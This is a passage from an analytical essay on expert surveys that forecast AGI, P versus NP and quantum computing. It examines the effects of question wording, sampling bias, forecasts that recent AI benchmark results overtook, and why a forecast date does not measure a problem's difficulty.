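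Moravec's paradox suggests that wiring a house would be harder for machines than research. Perhaps the researchers overestimated the difficulty of their own work because they know its problems so well, while few of them have wired a house.

### Fifty-six years between two wordings

The 2024 survey's forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation better and more cheaply than people are 56 years apart. In each of the three earlier surveys, the gap was more than sixty years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it seems that machines that can do every task could also do every occupation, or very nearly. Both forecasts can't be right unless respondents understand the two questions differently.

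Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the other question doesn't. Respondents also had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before forecasting the automation of everything. Thinking about a surgeon may make people more cautious than thinking about "every task". Some may also have forecast when employers would replace people, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

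The two wordings produce much closer forecasts at lower probabilities than at higher ones. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and the automation of every occupation a 10% chance by 2037.

The later date, for occupations, is also much less stable. Between the 10% and 50% points, the curve for HLMI rises by about two percentage points a year, and the curve for occupations by only about half a point. If everyone became five points more confident, the HLMI date would move two or three years earlier and the date for occupations about ten. This helps explain how the date for occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

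Experts' predicted dates for HLMI also depend on how the question is phrased. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others gave its chance of arriving within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. People who named years expected a 50% chance within 17 years, while people who gave probabilities expected it within 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they weight both equally.

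Gasarch asked people to name a date, while the quantum survey asked for probabilities within fixed periods. Comparing each with the HLMI forecast made by the same method puts P versus NP in the 2050s against HLMI in 2040, and the quantum computer between 2035 and 2040 against HLMI in 2057. The quantum computer still comes first and P versus NP last, unless one uses the date for automating every occupation.

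AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations. This avoids choosing one wording arbitrarily, but the resulting date falls between two forecasts more than half a century apart and can't show what the respondents really expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's wording creates a different problem, because its panellists forecast what the panel will say. Most of them might agree that AGI exists years after a machine first meets the definition, or before one does. The institute once confused this kind of forecast with a forecast of the event itself. In an earlier survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. An expert could be certain that exactly 23% would choose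 it, and therefore that most would not. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute corrected its report after criticism.

### Who answers

AI researchers forecast AGI, theorists forecast P versus NP and quantum specialists forecast the quantum computer. If people in one field are more optimistic about their own work than people in another, their dates will differ even when the problems are equally hard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But the superforecasters, most of whom don't work in AI, gave almost the same date for AGI as the experts, which suggests that professional optimism doesn't fully explain the experts' date.

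Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, 15% responded in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably also included too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its addresses. Forecasts also varied with background, and in the 2023 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

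The quantum survey is small, with 37 respondents in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. Between the last two surveys, the higher estimate for the next ten years rose from 34% to 49%. PostQuantum points out that if two or three people choose a different band, the average can move enough to make headlines. None of the respondents were based in China, although they named it as the most likely challenger to North America. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that both its authors also work for evolutionQ, a company that sells protection against quantum computers. They therefore have an interest in early dates, but the estimates come from the experts surveyed, and the wording of the question hasn't changed since 2019.

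### Forecasts that events overtook

When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in spring 2026, the longest software tasks that an AI system could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

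The median expert also gave an even chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. That may already have happened. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, about five times its 80% horizon. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was reported in November to be a working week. If the same ratio applies, its 80% horizon is roughly eight hours. This estimate is uncertain because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

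LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming problems, shows a similar error. The forecast for 2026 was a score of 14%, but AI systems reached 33%.

Experts also disagreed about mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the institute's panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. After the proofs of 2026, the higher estimate looks much more accurate.

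The people who expected rapid progress on benchmarks and mathematics have done well so far, and experts who keep being surprised in one direction should probably adjust their forecasts. But these errors don't justify making every AGI forecast earlier, because none of the results tests a forecast of AGI itself. Somebody could underestimate progress in mathematics and still be right about how long it will take to build a robot electrician.

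Experts have also been too optimistic. In Gasarch's first poll, 17 of the hundred respondents expected somebody to resolve P versus NP by the end of 2019, including five who chose a date before 2010. In surveys from 2019 to 2021, quantum specialists gave higher chances of success by the mid-2030s than they did in the next two surveys, after which their estimates rose again.

All the surveys in the table are also older than some of the most important evidence. Gasarch collected his latest answers in 2018, before AI systems could help much with research mathematics, though one respondent, Ryan Krusinga, already thought that artificial mathematicians would bring the solution sooner than people expected. The quantum survey closed before the designs that need fewer than 100,000 qubits appeared. AI Impacts surveyed researchers almost two years before autumn 2026.

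More recent opinions about AGI are harder to interpret. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. About 22% said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, a less demanding standard than HLMI. The sample was also small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part.

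In November some well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates much closer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects AI systems to start improving themselves at explosive speed in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mother Jones adds that such warnings come from a small circle of people and that others strongly dispute many of their premises. Opinion can change faster than anyone surveys it, as these forecasts show, but they can't replace a survey of the whole field.

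### Why a date doesn't measure difficulty

Even a perfect forecast of when a problem will be solved wouldn't measure how hard it is, because a harder problem can be solved first if many more people work on it.

AI researchers think that effort and money affect progress. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine that only half as much of each of five inputs had been available over the previous decade: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computation would have held AI back the most, but that a shortage of any of the five would have slowed progress substantially. Their date for HLMI must therefore include a guess about future budgets. If investors lost interest, the date would move later even though the problem was no harder.

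Something similar seems to have happened in quantum computing. PostQuantum reports that Mosca and Piani attribute the lower estimates of 2022 and 2023 partly to scarcer venture capital and a temporary pause in some research programmes after the pandemic, neither of which made it harder to factor a 617-digit number.

It's less clear why the expected date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys gave researchers evidence that some parts of the problem were easier than they had thought, and it also brought a lot of money into AI. The surveys can't separate these two effects.

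People can consider a problem hard and still expect a solution soon. In the Cybernews poll, about 52% of respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it already exists or will arrive within five years. Those shares add up to about 118%, so at least about 18% of respondents gave both answers. The two answers are compatible, because someone can expect a breakthrough soon if they expect enough talented people and machines to work on the problem. Some of these respondents may also have misread a question.

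Experts can also predict a late date for reasons other than the amount of work a problem requires. Eleven people in Gasarch's 2019 poll said that nobody will ever resolve P versus NP. William Hoza was one of them, because he suspects that mathematicians will someday prove that no proof of P ≠ NP exists. If he is right, more work would not produce a proof.

Surveys could ask about difficulty directly. Grace and colleagues did so for one problem, getting advanced AI to do what people want rather than exactly what they ask for. About 36% of respondents called it harder than other problems in AI, and 21% called it much harder. A similar question could compare AGI with P versus NP, ideally by asking how many years of work each still needs, but few people know both fields well enough to answer.
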